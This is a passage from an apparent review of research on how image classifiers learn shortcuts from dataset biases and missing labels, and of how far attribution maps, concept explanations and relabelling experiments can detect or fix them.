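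The feeder, the graffiti and the leaves are companion objects with no category in ImageNet's usual list of 1,000. ImageNet-21k has about 21,800 categories, including bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better, which is expected if pictures of feeders without hummingbirds weaken the shortcut. But pretraining also gave them many other new images and categories, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 categories then lowered ViT-B's score from 0.931 to 0.917, and the flagpole category remained strongly affected.

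### Counting which parts of a picture matter

Named regions are easier to count across images than pixel positions. For a counterfactual frequency table, a segmentation model divides each image into regions with names such as "rock" or "person". A program edits one region at a time, by blurring it or painting in something else, and runs the classifier again. If the predicted category changes, the program records the region's name. The table lists how many times each name was recorded.

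Hinns and Martens trained a classifier on photographs of six activities, each tied to one kind of setting. It was right on 99.4% of the training images but only 21.4% of test images with other settings. In the climbing category, 46.2% of the edits that changed the classifier's answer were to rock. They found this without using the test images. They also replaced the water in ImageNet's rowing boat pictures with grass, and a standard ResNet-50 changed its answer about 70% of the time. Both shortcuts came from the choice of pictures. However, the program that painted in the grass sometimes distorted people's faces or added text, which could also have changed the answer.

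Rare cues are harder to detect. The researchers planted a watermark on 10% of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras, which was 5% of all pictures. Editing the watermark changed the classifier's answer in only 1.2% of images, less often than editing trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and several other regions. Among images that contained the edited region, the watermark ranked first at 24.5%, but banners followed at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%. An auditor who didn't know about the watermark would have had little reason to single it out. The program painted over the watermarks but blurred most other regions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

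Segment attribution tables avoid the editing. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, build these tables by averaging an attribution map over each named region, ranking the regions within each picture, and averaging the ranks over many pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures of horses and zebras, with watermarks on a varying share of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the usual test would hardly have shown the shortcut.

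This test was easy because all the test images used for the tables had a watermark and the researchers had told the segmentation model to look for one. In an ordinary audit, the segmentation model's omissions can affect the results. In one version of the table, a region that the model failed to detect counts as having no influence and ranks last, so an incompletely labelled explanation can hide a cue just as an incompletely labelled dataset can hide an object. The tables also use absolute values, so a region that counts strongly against a category looks the same as one that counts strongly for it.

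### Tracing an error back to the training images

All of these methods analyze the picture being classified, but the cause of an error may be visible only in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the sheep pictures. On test pictures without the square, it often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not help explain the errors, because the missing square had caused them.

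Their method first finds the training images that matter for a given test image. Training on an image moves the network's internal numbers $\theta$ in some direction, given by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The method compares the directions for a training image and a test image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{train}})\big)$$

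A further training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image if $S$ is close to 1, and would increase that loss if $S$ is negative. The method then computes how $S$ would change with each pixel of the training image, averages the result over many slightly noisy copies, and displays it as a map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

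To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, blanked out the rest, and took one training step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. The difference was no longer clear when they kept 70%.

In another example, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. Of the two training images that contributed most to the error, one showed a Dalmatian and the other showed a dog and a sheep together, with the dog highlighted. If the second image is labeled only "dog", the audit has exposed a missing "sheep" label.

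The same should happen with the unlabelled bicycles in kitchens. Training on one lowers the bicycle score, while a correctly labelled test bicycle should get a higher score, so $S$ should be negative. If the classifier misses a bicycle in a kitchen, the training images ranked most harmful for that test image should then include many kitchen pictures with unlabelled bicycles. Bacha and George didn't run this test, but it would be a more direct way to search for harmful omissions than any map of the test image.

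### Maps that point to unlabelled objects

A map can also reveal a gap in the labels without revealing a shortcut. *Pushing One Pair of Labels Apart Each Time in Multi-Label Learning* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2023) trained classifiers on COCO with one randomly chosen label per image. Its loss focuses on two scores at a time, the recorded label's score and the highest score among the unrecorded labels. This reduces the influence of the many labels assumed absent, and it raised mAP to 68.9, from 64.9 with assume-negative training.

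In two of seven COCO test images, Grad-CAM maps highlighted objects that COCO's labels leave out, including a potted plant and a car in the same image. The classifier could find such objects because labels had been deleted from the training data at random, so no type of scene became evidence that an object was absent.

This is encouraging but slight evidence. The researchers chose the pictures, and they don't report how often a map highlighted an object that wasn't there. Grad-CAM also has to be given a category to explain, so the classifier's score for "car" is the reason to look for one, and the map only helps a person find it. Li and colleagues say that even people can hardly recognise the car, so the classifier may have inferred it partly from the street around it. Kim and colleagues compared class activation maps and found weaker peaks after training on partial labels, so maps may be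 faintest for the categories that annotators omit most.

### Telling a missing label from a shortcut

A shortcut and a missing label can look the same at first. Suppose a test picture has no "keyboard" label, but a classifier gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.95 and the explanation map highlights one corner of the desk. How to interpret this depends on whether the picture contains a keyboard, which can't be determined from the score or the map. Someone has to look at the picture, preferably without knowing the prediction, since people tend to accept suggested labels.

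| | A keyboard is visible | No keyboard is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the keyboard, or something resembling one | Missing label | Confusion with a similar object |
| The map highlights something else, such as a mouse | Missing label, and probably a shortcut too | Probably a shortcut |

Reviews of ImageNet errors also separate shortcuts from missing labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) counts an error as over-reliance on context only if the predicted category is absent from the picture. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* lists errors caused by multiple labels separately from spurious correlations, and has another group for objects that ImageNet has no category for. Two people checked each Spurious ImageNet picture for the same purpose, because if a hummingbird had been hidden behind a feeder, the apparent shortcut would have been a correct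 answer.

The lower left case is easy to overlook because once the auditor adds the missing label, the prediction counts as correct and drops out of the list of errors, even though the classifier may have relied on the mouse. Editing the picture can show whether it did. If the score stays high when the keyboard is painted over but falls when the mouse is painted over, the classifier depends on the mouse. The repair method SPIRE starts from edits of this kind. Such edits are useful because maps can mislead. Controlled tests suggest that maps sometimes highlight whatever stands out in a picture.

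After finding a shortcut, the auditor still needs to know whether it comes from the labels or from the choice of images. If a classifier relies on a mouse to recognise a keyboard, the auditor must search the training images for keyboards without a mouse nearby. If there are hardly any, the choice of images is the cause. If there are 200 and annotators labelled only 40 of them, compared with 90% of keyboards beside a mouse, the labelling propensities are 0.2 and 0.9, and relabelling should help.

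None of these audits traced a shortcut to missing labels, but this is only weak evidence that such shortcuts are rare. The theory predicts that uneven omission makes a setting count against an object, so the typical symptom is a low score for a visible bicycle rather than a confident false alarm. The audits mostly looked for evidence in favour of an object. Grad-CAM discards negative values, SpuFix removes only positive contributions, and $\mu$ counts only positive relevance. Relevance propagation keeps negative values, and it showed that the Fisher classifier treated a human face as evidence against "sheep". Such a finding is a reason to check whether annotators had left sheep unlabelled in pictures with people.

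### An audit procedure

The cases suggest the following procedure for one category.

1. Have annotators thoroughly relabel a random sample of training and test images without seeing any model's proposals. Compare the new labels with the old ones separately for each setting, to see whether the labelling propensity varies.
2. Compute attribution maps for all images of the category, and for pictures where the object is visible but the score is low. Keep the negative values. Group the maps by position, which can reveal something as unexpected as padding, and by named region, which can reveal cues that move around.
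3. For each suspected cue, collect pictures that show the cue without the object and the object without the cue. Choose them without using the classifier's scores, and have two people confirm what each one shows.
4. Remove the cue from some pictures and add it to others. Make the same kind of edit to an unrelated region of similar size, to check that the editing itself doesn't change the answer.
5. For a sample of the errors, trace the most helpful and most harmful training images and check their labels.
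6. Depending on the cause, relabel the pictures, collect different ones, or change the way a program prepares them.
7. Report how many categories and cues were checked, including those where nothing turned up.

The last step matters because published audits are a biased sample. Teams that see nothing odd in their maps have little to write about, and teams that miss a shortcut don't know they missed it. If 100 teams audited their classifiers and only the five that found something striking published, readers would see five successes out of five. We know that researchers failed to notice the aeroplane padding by eye only because they later found it by another method. In both watermark tests, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so the tests show that a method can confirm a known cue, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

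Neuhaus and colleagues come closest to reporting a rate, since they searched all 1,000 categories and found spurious components in 230. The other 770 may also have shortcuts. The inspectors saw only ten components per category, chosen because they produced confident predictions of that category, so they probably would not have seen a setting that lowers a category's score.

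## Controlled tests of whether explanations detect shortcuts

An attribution map that highlights a copyright tag is evidence of reliance on the tag only if the map would look different for a classifier that ignores the tag. The audits rarely included such a classifier for comparison, but researchers can create one.

Researchers plant a cue, such as a watermark, mostly in the training pictures of one category, so that a classifier trained on them learns to use it. They train a second classifier on the same pictures with the cue spread evenly across categories or left out. They use test scores or edited pictures to confirm which classifier relies on the cue, then explain both classifiers' outputs for the same test pictures. An explanation that looks the same for both can't reveal the shortcut.

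### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the collection. One had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, one had it on half of each, and one had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the photos and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUC for ranking dogs above cats.

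| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut. They did better without any watermarks than with evenly spread ones, presumably because removing the cue from every picture lowers all the dog scores and preserves more of their order. The networks trained on evenly spread watermarks did equally well in all three tests.

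Clark and colleagues then made attribution maps for test pictures with and without the watermark. They used five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map they computed

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance per pixel in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance per pixel in the whole picture}}$$

For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 when the test picture had no watermark and about 2 when it had one. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on lopsided or evenly spread watermarks explained only 2–3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

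The 2–3% may understate the effect of training, because the calculation seems to pool pictures with and without the watermark, and training made almost no difference for those without it. But even on watermarked pictures alone, Clark and colleagues found the results for lopsided and balanced training hard to tell apart by eye, except with one version of relevance propagation. The difference was statistically significant for every method, so an average over thousands of maps contains some information about the shortcut, though a single map contains very little.

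A high score for the watermark can be correct. A network trained on evenly spread watermarks may use the mark to work out how much it brightens the fur underneath, and subtract that. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. It doesn't indicate whether the animal is a dog, but the network needs it to interpret the pixels that do. Correcting the network to stop it using the watermark would then make it worse. Suppression can't explain the high scores from networks trained without watermarks, although an unfamiliar mark may still disturb their outputs.

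Another experiment points to brightness as a cause. Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel values, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but the bright watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation assigned to its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for networks trained with watermarks. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's effect on the output by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, usually zero, so a bright pixel coded near zero gets almost no importance, whatever the network has learned about it.

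A shortcut that covered the whole picture gave similar results. Clark and colleagues darkened half of a set of animal pictures from COCO and brightened half of a set of vehicle pictures. Networks trained on them had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when both categories had equal shares of dark and bright pictures. With four of the five methods, the importance of lightness varied with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network had been trained. With the fifth, deconvolution, lightness gained importance in darkened and brightened pictures only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

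### What remains of the horse tag

These results cast doubt on the best-known success of attribution maps. Relevance propagation highlighted the copyright tag on Pascal VOC's horse pictures, but it might have done so even for a classifier that ignored the tag. Using the horse study's settings, Clark and colleagues found that relevance propagation also highlighted watermarks for networks that had not learned such a shortcut.

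The conclusion about the horse classifier doesn't depend on the maps, because erasing and pasting the tag changed the classifier's predictions. The maps also highlighted the tag for only one of the two classifiers. If they highlighted it only because it was conspicuous, we would expect them to do so for both, though the classifiers' very different designs could also explain the difference.

Hinns and Martens provide better evidence that maps can respond to training. The watermark looked equally conspicuous in all their test pictures, but it stood out in their tables only for networks trained with it on enough of the zebra pictures. Like Clark and colleagues, they ignored the sign of the importance, so discarding the sign doesn't by itself destroy the information. Their tables average ranks over many pictures, which may reveal a difference too small to see in one map. Their watermark also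 appeared on only one of the two categories, which makes it a stronger cue than one that appears on some cats too.

Discarding the sign loses information, so a signed map might still separate networks that the unsigned ones could not. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network, used each method's default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM. Their results are a strong reason not to treat a highlighted object as proof of a shortcut, but they don't show that every kind of map is useless for finding places to edit.

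### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help an auditor detect a shortcut they don't already suspect. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each case, they made one category correlate with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

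They measured reliance by adding the cue to pictures that a network had assigned to other categories. They counted the network as having the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers changed to the category tied to the cue, and as clean if fewer than 10% did so for every cue and category. They then compared attribution maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the range across four attribution methods for the tag.

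| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, with an outline of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean network on tagged pictures, with an outline of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut and clean networks on untagged pictures | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but on the dog pictures they highlighted it almost as clearly for networks that didn't use it as for networks that did. This false alarm matches the results for watermarked cats and dogs. The methods did worse on the blurred background, which they could not reliably identify even for networks that depended on it.

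The bottom row shows results for an auditor who has only ordinary, untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not reveal the shortcut, but the scores are hard to interpret. By their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so several methods gave clearly different maps for the two networks. However, two clean networks might differ just as much, and a person might not recognize the difference as a sign of a defect.

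They also tested TCAV, which explains a network through concepts that the auditor chooses. It takes example pictures of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and finds the direction in the network's features that separates them from other pictures. It then measures how a small step in that direction would change a category's score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. But the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean networks, so TCAV would not have alerted an auditor who didn't think to test for a tag.

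Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious cues and others had not. The median ratings of the network with a shortcut were as follows:

| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
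|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Among the others, every explanation still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. People who had not been told about cues and saw maps or TCAV scores gave a clean network a 4, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious about the faulty network, but not enough to stop its use.

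Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the method and part of the conclusion. They point out that structural similarity has no natural zero point for this purpose. In a simulated test of detecting a known cue, ideal maps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965.

They instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network it came from had a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes, and reserved 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 72–83% of the time with Integrated Gradients maps from one collection of shapes and 99–100% with maps from another, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the second collection, it was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to categories unconnected with it, although people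 could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

The maps therefore contain information that people overlook. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks known to have the same shortcut, and an auditor facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have such examples. A more realistic test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, for example, and then test whether it recognises networks that rely on noise. The shapes were also far simpler than photographs.

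Auditors may need less prior suspicion of a particular cue if they trace errors to training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to start from a test picture that contains the suspected cue. Bacha and George started from misclassified sheep without a red square and still found training sheep that had one. As they put the square on more of the training sheep, the network misclassified more sheep and their maps gave the square's pixels more importance. They could use the errors to choose which test pictures to start with, but this doesn't prove that an auditor would have understood the maps.

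### Comparison with a reference model

If conspicuous things show up in every map, an auditor can compare maps from several models and look for differences. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that does this with three models. In one experiment, the audited model recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Its 10,000 training pictures included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. A reference model learned the same task from a much better balanced set, and a third model learned to recognise gender.

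OSCAR divides the pictures into a grid, ranks the squares of each map by importance and takes the median rank of each square over all test pictures. This gives one list of ranks per model: $u$ for the audited model, $v$ for the gender model and $w$ for the reference. It then predicts $u$ and $v$ from $w$ with straight lines, $\hat u(w)$ and $\hat v(w)$, and correlates what is left over:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(u-\hat u(w),\; v-\hat v(w)\big)$$

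If a bright background ranks high in all three models, it contributes little to $\rho$ because the reference accounts for much of its ranking. If the hair and gender models both give the jaw more importance than the reference would predict, $\rho$ rises. Because the correlation is a sum over the squares, OSCAR can also show which squares contribute most.

For a ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.96 on the celebrity pictures and about 0.9 on chest X-rays where a lung condition was tied to sex. It fell as Achara and colleagues added pictures that broke the link, so unlike the ratio in the watermark test, it clearly responded to training. It approached zero on the X-rays and became negative on the celebrity pictures. They interpret the negative value as the model avoiding regions that reveal gender. Because $\rho$ can be negative when the training data are balanced, it is harder to choose a cutoff below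 which a model counts as safe.

They checked the maps by using them to reduce the shortcut. Without retraining the hair model, they reduced the influence of squares associated with gender and increased that of squares associated with the task. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%. When they shuffled the same values to other positions, accuracy stayed at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the positions mattered. On the X-rays, one network gained only four points and another became slightly worse.

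The method also distinguishes the information encoded in a model's features from the information the model uses to make predictions. A simple classifier could predict gender from the reference model's features almost as well as from the audited model's (AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98), although the reference model was much fairer. Finding a cue in a network's features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut.

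OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, enough pictures to train a balanced reference, and pictures that line up, as cropped faces and X-rays do. Bicycles can appear anywhere in a photograph, so averaging by position would blur the results. For shortcuts caused by missing labels, the obvious reference would be a model trained on a thoroughly relabelled sample, and the third model could recognise kitchens. The auditor should explain the answer "no bicycle", because a kitchen becomes evidence for that answer when bicycles are left unlabelled more often in kitchens than elsewhere.

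A single average can also hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the correlation for each picture and group pictures whose maps have similar patterns. Across five datasets, they found that one dataset could contain several groups with distinct patterns and different error rates. They point out that a square contributes positively when both models give it more importance than the reference predicts, but also when both give it less. A bright square on such a map can therefore mark something that both models gave less importance than predicted.

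### Hiding the cue

Editing the picture is a more direct test, because it measures what the model does. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate it for any concept that an auditor can name. SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, finds the 50 pictures in a collection that best fit a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling". It then compares each small patch with the concept. The program hides patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the picture's average, usually about 7% of them. If $M(x)$ is the model's probability for a category and $\tilde x$ is the picture with the concept hidden, the concept's importance in that picture is

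$$M(x) - M(\tilde x)$$

The program averages this over the pictures and divides by the standard deviation, so that a concept with erratic effects gets a lower score.

Hiding part of a picture adds something new, such as a black patch, which may also affect the model. To limit this, the program tries seven ways of filling the patches, including blurring and plain colours. It keeps the one whose effect on SigLIP's description of the picture is closest to the effect of removing the concept.

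Tokas and colleagues compared the results with a standard, the effect of blacking out carefully outlined regions. Their method agreed with this standard better than TCAV did. TCAV's rank correlations were only 0.19–0.32 on celebrity faces and 0.03–0.12 on COCO pictures. The comparison favours their method because both the method and the standard rely on hiding regions, and they ran a further experiment to address that objection.

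The method keeps the sign of the difference $M(x)-M(\tilde x)$, which matters for missing labels. If a laptop in the picture lowers the score for a visible cup, hiding the laptop gives a negative value. A whole kitchen is harder to hide without removing most of the photograph. The method also tests only concepts that someone has thought of, and SigLIP may fail to locate things that people seldom mention in text.

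### Explaining scenes by the objects in them

Concept-based explanations depend even more directly on dataset labels. For example, to learn why a network classifies certain pictures as bedrooms, an auditor runs it on a probe dataset, a set of pictures labeled for objects such as beds and lamps, and looks for objects that predict the network's output.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, use logistic regression for the simplest version. Let $a_k(x)$ be 1 if the labels of picture $x$ include concept $k$ and 0 otherwise. A program finds the weights $w_k$ for which

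$$P(\text{network answers "bedroom"}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k a_k(x))}}$$

best matches the network's actual answers, with a penalty proportional to $\sum_k |w_k|$ that sets unhelpful weights to zero. One such explanation gave "bed" a weight of 4.2, "sky" 1.3 and "sofa" −1.3, along with weights for 34 other concepts.

If annotators never labelled lamps, $a_{\text{lamp}}(x)$ is 0 for every picture. Changing the lamp's weight can't improve the match between the explanation and the network's answers, so the penalty sets that weight to zero, even if the network depends heavily on lamps. The explanation instead gives weight to labelled objects that often appear with lamps, such as bedside tables. It may therefore predict the network's answers well while identifying the wrong object.

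Partial labelling can do the opposite and make an irrelevant object look important. Take 100 bedrooms and 100 living rooms, with a lamp in half of each, and a network that classifies all of them correctly without using the lamps. With complete labels, half the pictures with a lamp are bedrooms and so are half of those without one, so the lamp gets no weight. Now suppose annotators recorded 45 of the 50 bedroom lamps but only 15 of the 50 in living rooms. Of the 60 pictures labelled "lamp", 45 (75%) are bedrooms, compared with 55 of the other 140 (39%). Without the penalty, a regression on lamps alone gives them a weight of

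$$\log\frac{45}{15} - \log\frac{55}{85} \approx 1.5$$

The auditor would see an apparent reliance on lamps that comes entirely from the probe dataset's annotators.

### One network, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on Places, with two probe datasets. One was ADE20K, with 19,733 pictures, and the other was a set of 10,103 pictures from Pascal. The concepts with the largest weights often had little in common:

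| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

An auditor who used only Pascal might report that the network uses dogs to recognise cornfields. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that Pascal and ADE20K lead to different explanations because their pictures contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K pictures. Their comparison doesn't separate this from differences in labelling. Relabelling the same pictures to a common standard would show how much of the disagreement comes from the annotators.

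Other concept-based methods had the same problem. NetDissect names single units of a network after the concepts that activate them most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names with the two datasets, including one named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, the two datasets gave nearly unrelated directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Each direction still identified its concept well within its own dataset.

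Ramaswamy and colleagues also object that many objects are harder to recognise than the scenes they are supposed to explain. When they trained simple classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network, all five concepts used to explain "bathroom" were harder to recognise than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises objects such as a toilet, shower and bathtub and then infers the room, as the explanation suggests. Incomplete annotation may exaggerate the difference, however, because a classifier that correctly finds an unlabelled towel or shower is marked wrong.

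People also have trouble using long explanations. In a study with 125 participants, they recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. With 8 concepts, they predicted the network's answer correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw example pictures instead. Individual results varied widely, so this is little or no advantage.

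### Allowing for missing evidence

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, try to stop explanations from depending on concepts that the probe dataset can't measure. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP instead of human labels to judge how well each picture matches a concept's name. Let $\theta_k$ be the angle between CLIP's representations of the picture and of concept $k$. Let $\alpha_k$ measure how poorly the explained network's own features can reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept. U-ACE then estimates the strength of the concept in the picture and the error of that estimate as

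$$m_k = \cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = \sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k$$

If the network's features contain no trace of the concept, $\cos\alpha_k$ is close to 0, so the strength is small and the error is large. U-ACE then fits weights that predict the network's scores from these strengths. Before seeing the data, it assumes each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the concept's average error and $\lambda$ is a constant. A large error therefore keeps the weight near zero unless the data strongly support a different value.

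Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal for 50 scenes. They ranked the concepts and measured how far each one moved, as a fraction of the list's length, when the probe dataset changed. The average shift was 0.41 for regression on human labels and for TCAV, 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods based on CLIP, and 0.19 for U-ACE.

Agreement between datasets doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that gave every concept the same score would agree perfectly. U-ACE also came closest to the explanations from human labels within each dataset, which is some evidence that its explanations are correct. But the explanations from human labels are an unreliable standard, because they changed so much between datasets.

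Tests with known cues are more informative. Piratla and colleagues pasted a letter U or Z onto pictures of cars and planes and varied how often each letter appeared with each category. U-ACE's score for the letter changed in the expected direction, but so did the other methods' scores. They also chose 40 ImageNet categories with a known spurious feature, such as the door behind a doormat, and gave each method 2,020 words to choose from. U-ACE ranked the feature among its top 10 concepts for 25 categories and among its top 50 for 36. The two other CLIP-based methods ranked it in the top 10 for 14 and 22 categories. The researchers gave examples of other highly ranked concepts that were wrong but didn't count them, so it isn't clear how many false leads an auditor would have to check.

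Using CLIP removes the need for object labels, but the probe pictures still have to contain the object. If they contain no lamps, for example, U-ACE gives the concept "lamp" high uncertainty and almost no importance. It also gives almost no importance to a concept that the network ignores. The ranking divides each estimated weight by its uncertainty, so "lamp" could rank near the bottom in either case. An auditor who reads only the ranking may conclude that lamps don't matter when the pictures simply lacked them, much as assume-negative training treats an unlabeled object as absent. Reading the weight and its uncertainty separately avoids this mistake and shows which objects the next set of probe pictures should include.

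## Experiments that repair the labels or the training

A repair can test what caused a shortcut. Suppose a classifier counts a kitchen as evidence against a bicycle. If a team completes the labels on the same photographs and retrains the same network in the same way, and the shortcut disappears, the missing labels must have caused it, because nothing else changed. If the shortcut remains, its cause lies elsewhere, for instance in which photographs the dataset contains. The test must measure reliance on context as well as accuracy, but most teams that corrected training labels measured only accuracy.

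### Localised labels for ImageNet

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, produced new labels for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Labelling them by hand would have taken too much work, since five experts in an earlier project had needed over three months for 2,000 images. They instead used EfficientNet-L2, a classifier that had learned from a much larger image collection before training on ImageNet. This kind of network normally averages its evidence over the whole image, but Yun and colleagues skipped that step and kept separate category scores for each square of a 15-by-15 grid.

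The grid matters because training programs usually train a network on random crops of each picture. On ImageNet's validation images, 8% of such crops don't overlap the labelled object. In a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn, a crop may contain only the barn, but its target is still "ox". This false positive is worse than a missing "barn" label because it directly trains the network to label a barn "ox". The theory of missing labels assumes that false positives don't occur. Under the new scheme, the program averages the grid scores inside the crop and uses the resulting probabilities as the target.

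| Labels used to train a ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% |
| New, one category per image | 77.5% |
| New, several categories per image | 78.5% |
| New, one category per crop | 78.4% |
| New, several categories per crop | 78.9% |

The second row has the same format as the original labels, so it shows that having a machine choose the label doesn't help by itself. Allowing several categories and matching the labels to the crop each add about a point.

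Yun and colleagues also tested reliance on context by putting objects on backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier. Accuracy on this test rose from 25.9% to 34.6%, a far larger gain than on ordinary pictures. They credit the localised labels, but they compared the four kinds of new labels only by accuracy on ordinary pictures. The gain could come from adding missing labels, from removing false ones from crops, or from imitating a stronger network. Running the background test on the networks in the table would separate these explanations.

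In a further experiment on COCO, matching labels to crops raised mAP from 69.0 to 73.2, even though it added no categories. The program used the human-drawn outlines to drop the labels of objects outside each crop.

Machine labels can also pass on the habits of the original annotators, because the labelling network has learned how often people chose each label for similar pictures. If they chose "ox" for 90% of pictures with an ox and a barn, the network learns to give "ox" 0.9 and "barn" 0.1, and the new labels repeat that preference. Labels from a weaker labelling network lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Relabelling took about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 328 for training the ResNet-50.

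### Retraining on new boxes

Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, asked trained annotators to redraw the boxes for five categories in 80,067 COCO images and five categories in 5,000 Open Images pictures. The number of boxes rose by 44% in COCO and 47% in Open Images. The researchers then trained detectors on either the old or the new labels and tested each detector against both sets. The table gives mAP for two of the detectors.

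| Dataset and detector | Old test labels, old training | Old test labels, new training | New test labels, old training | New test labels, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 35.2 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| Open Images, Faster R-CNN | 38.7 | 34.9 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| Open Images, YOLOv3 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 | 41.7 |

Ma and colleagues report that re-annotation hurt performance on COCO and helped on Open Images. But they compare the first column of scores with the last, and both the training and test labels differ between those columns. With the test labels held fixed, all five detectors did better on Open Images when the training labels followed the same rules as the test labels. On COCO's new test labels, the new training labels helped Faster R-CNN by 1.8 points and made little difference to the other three detectors.

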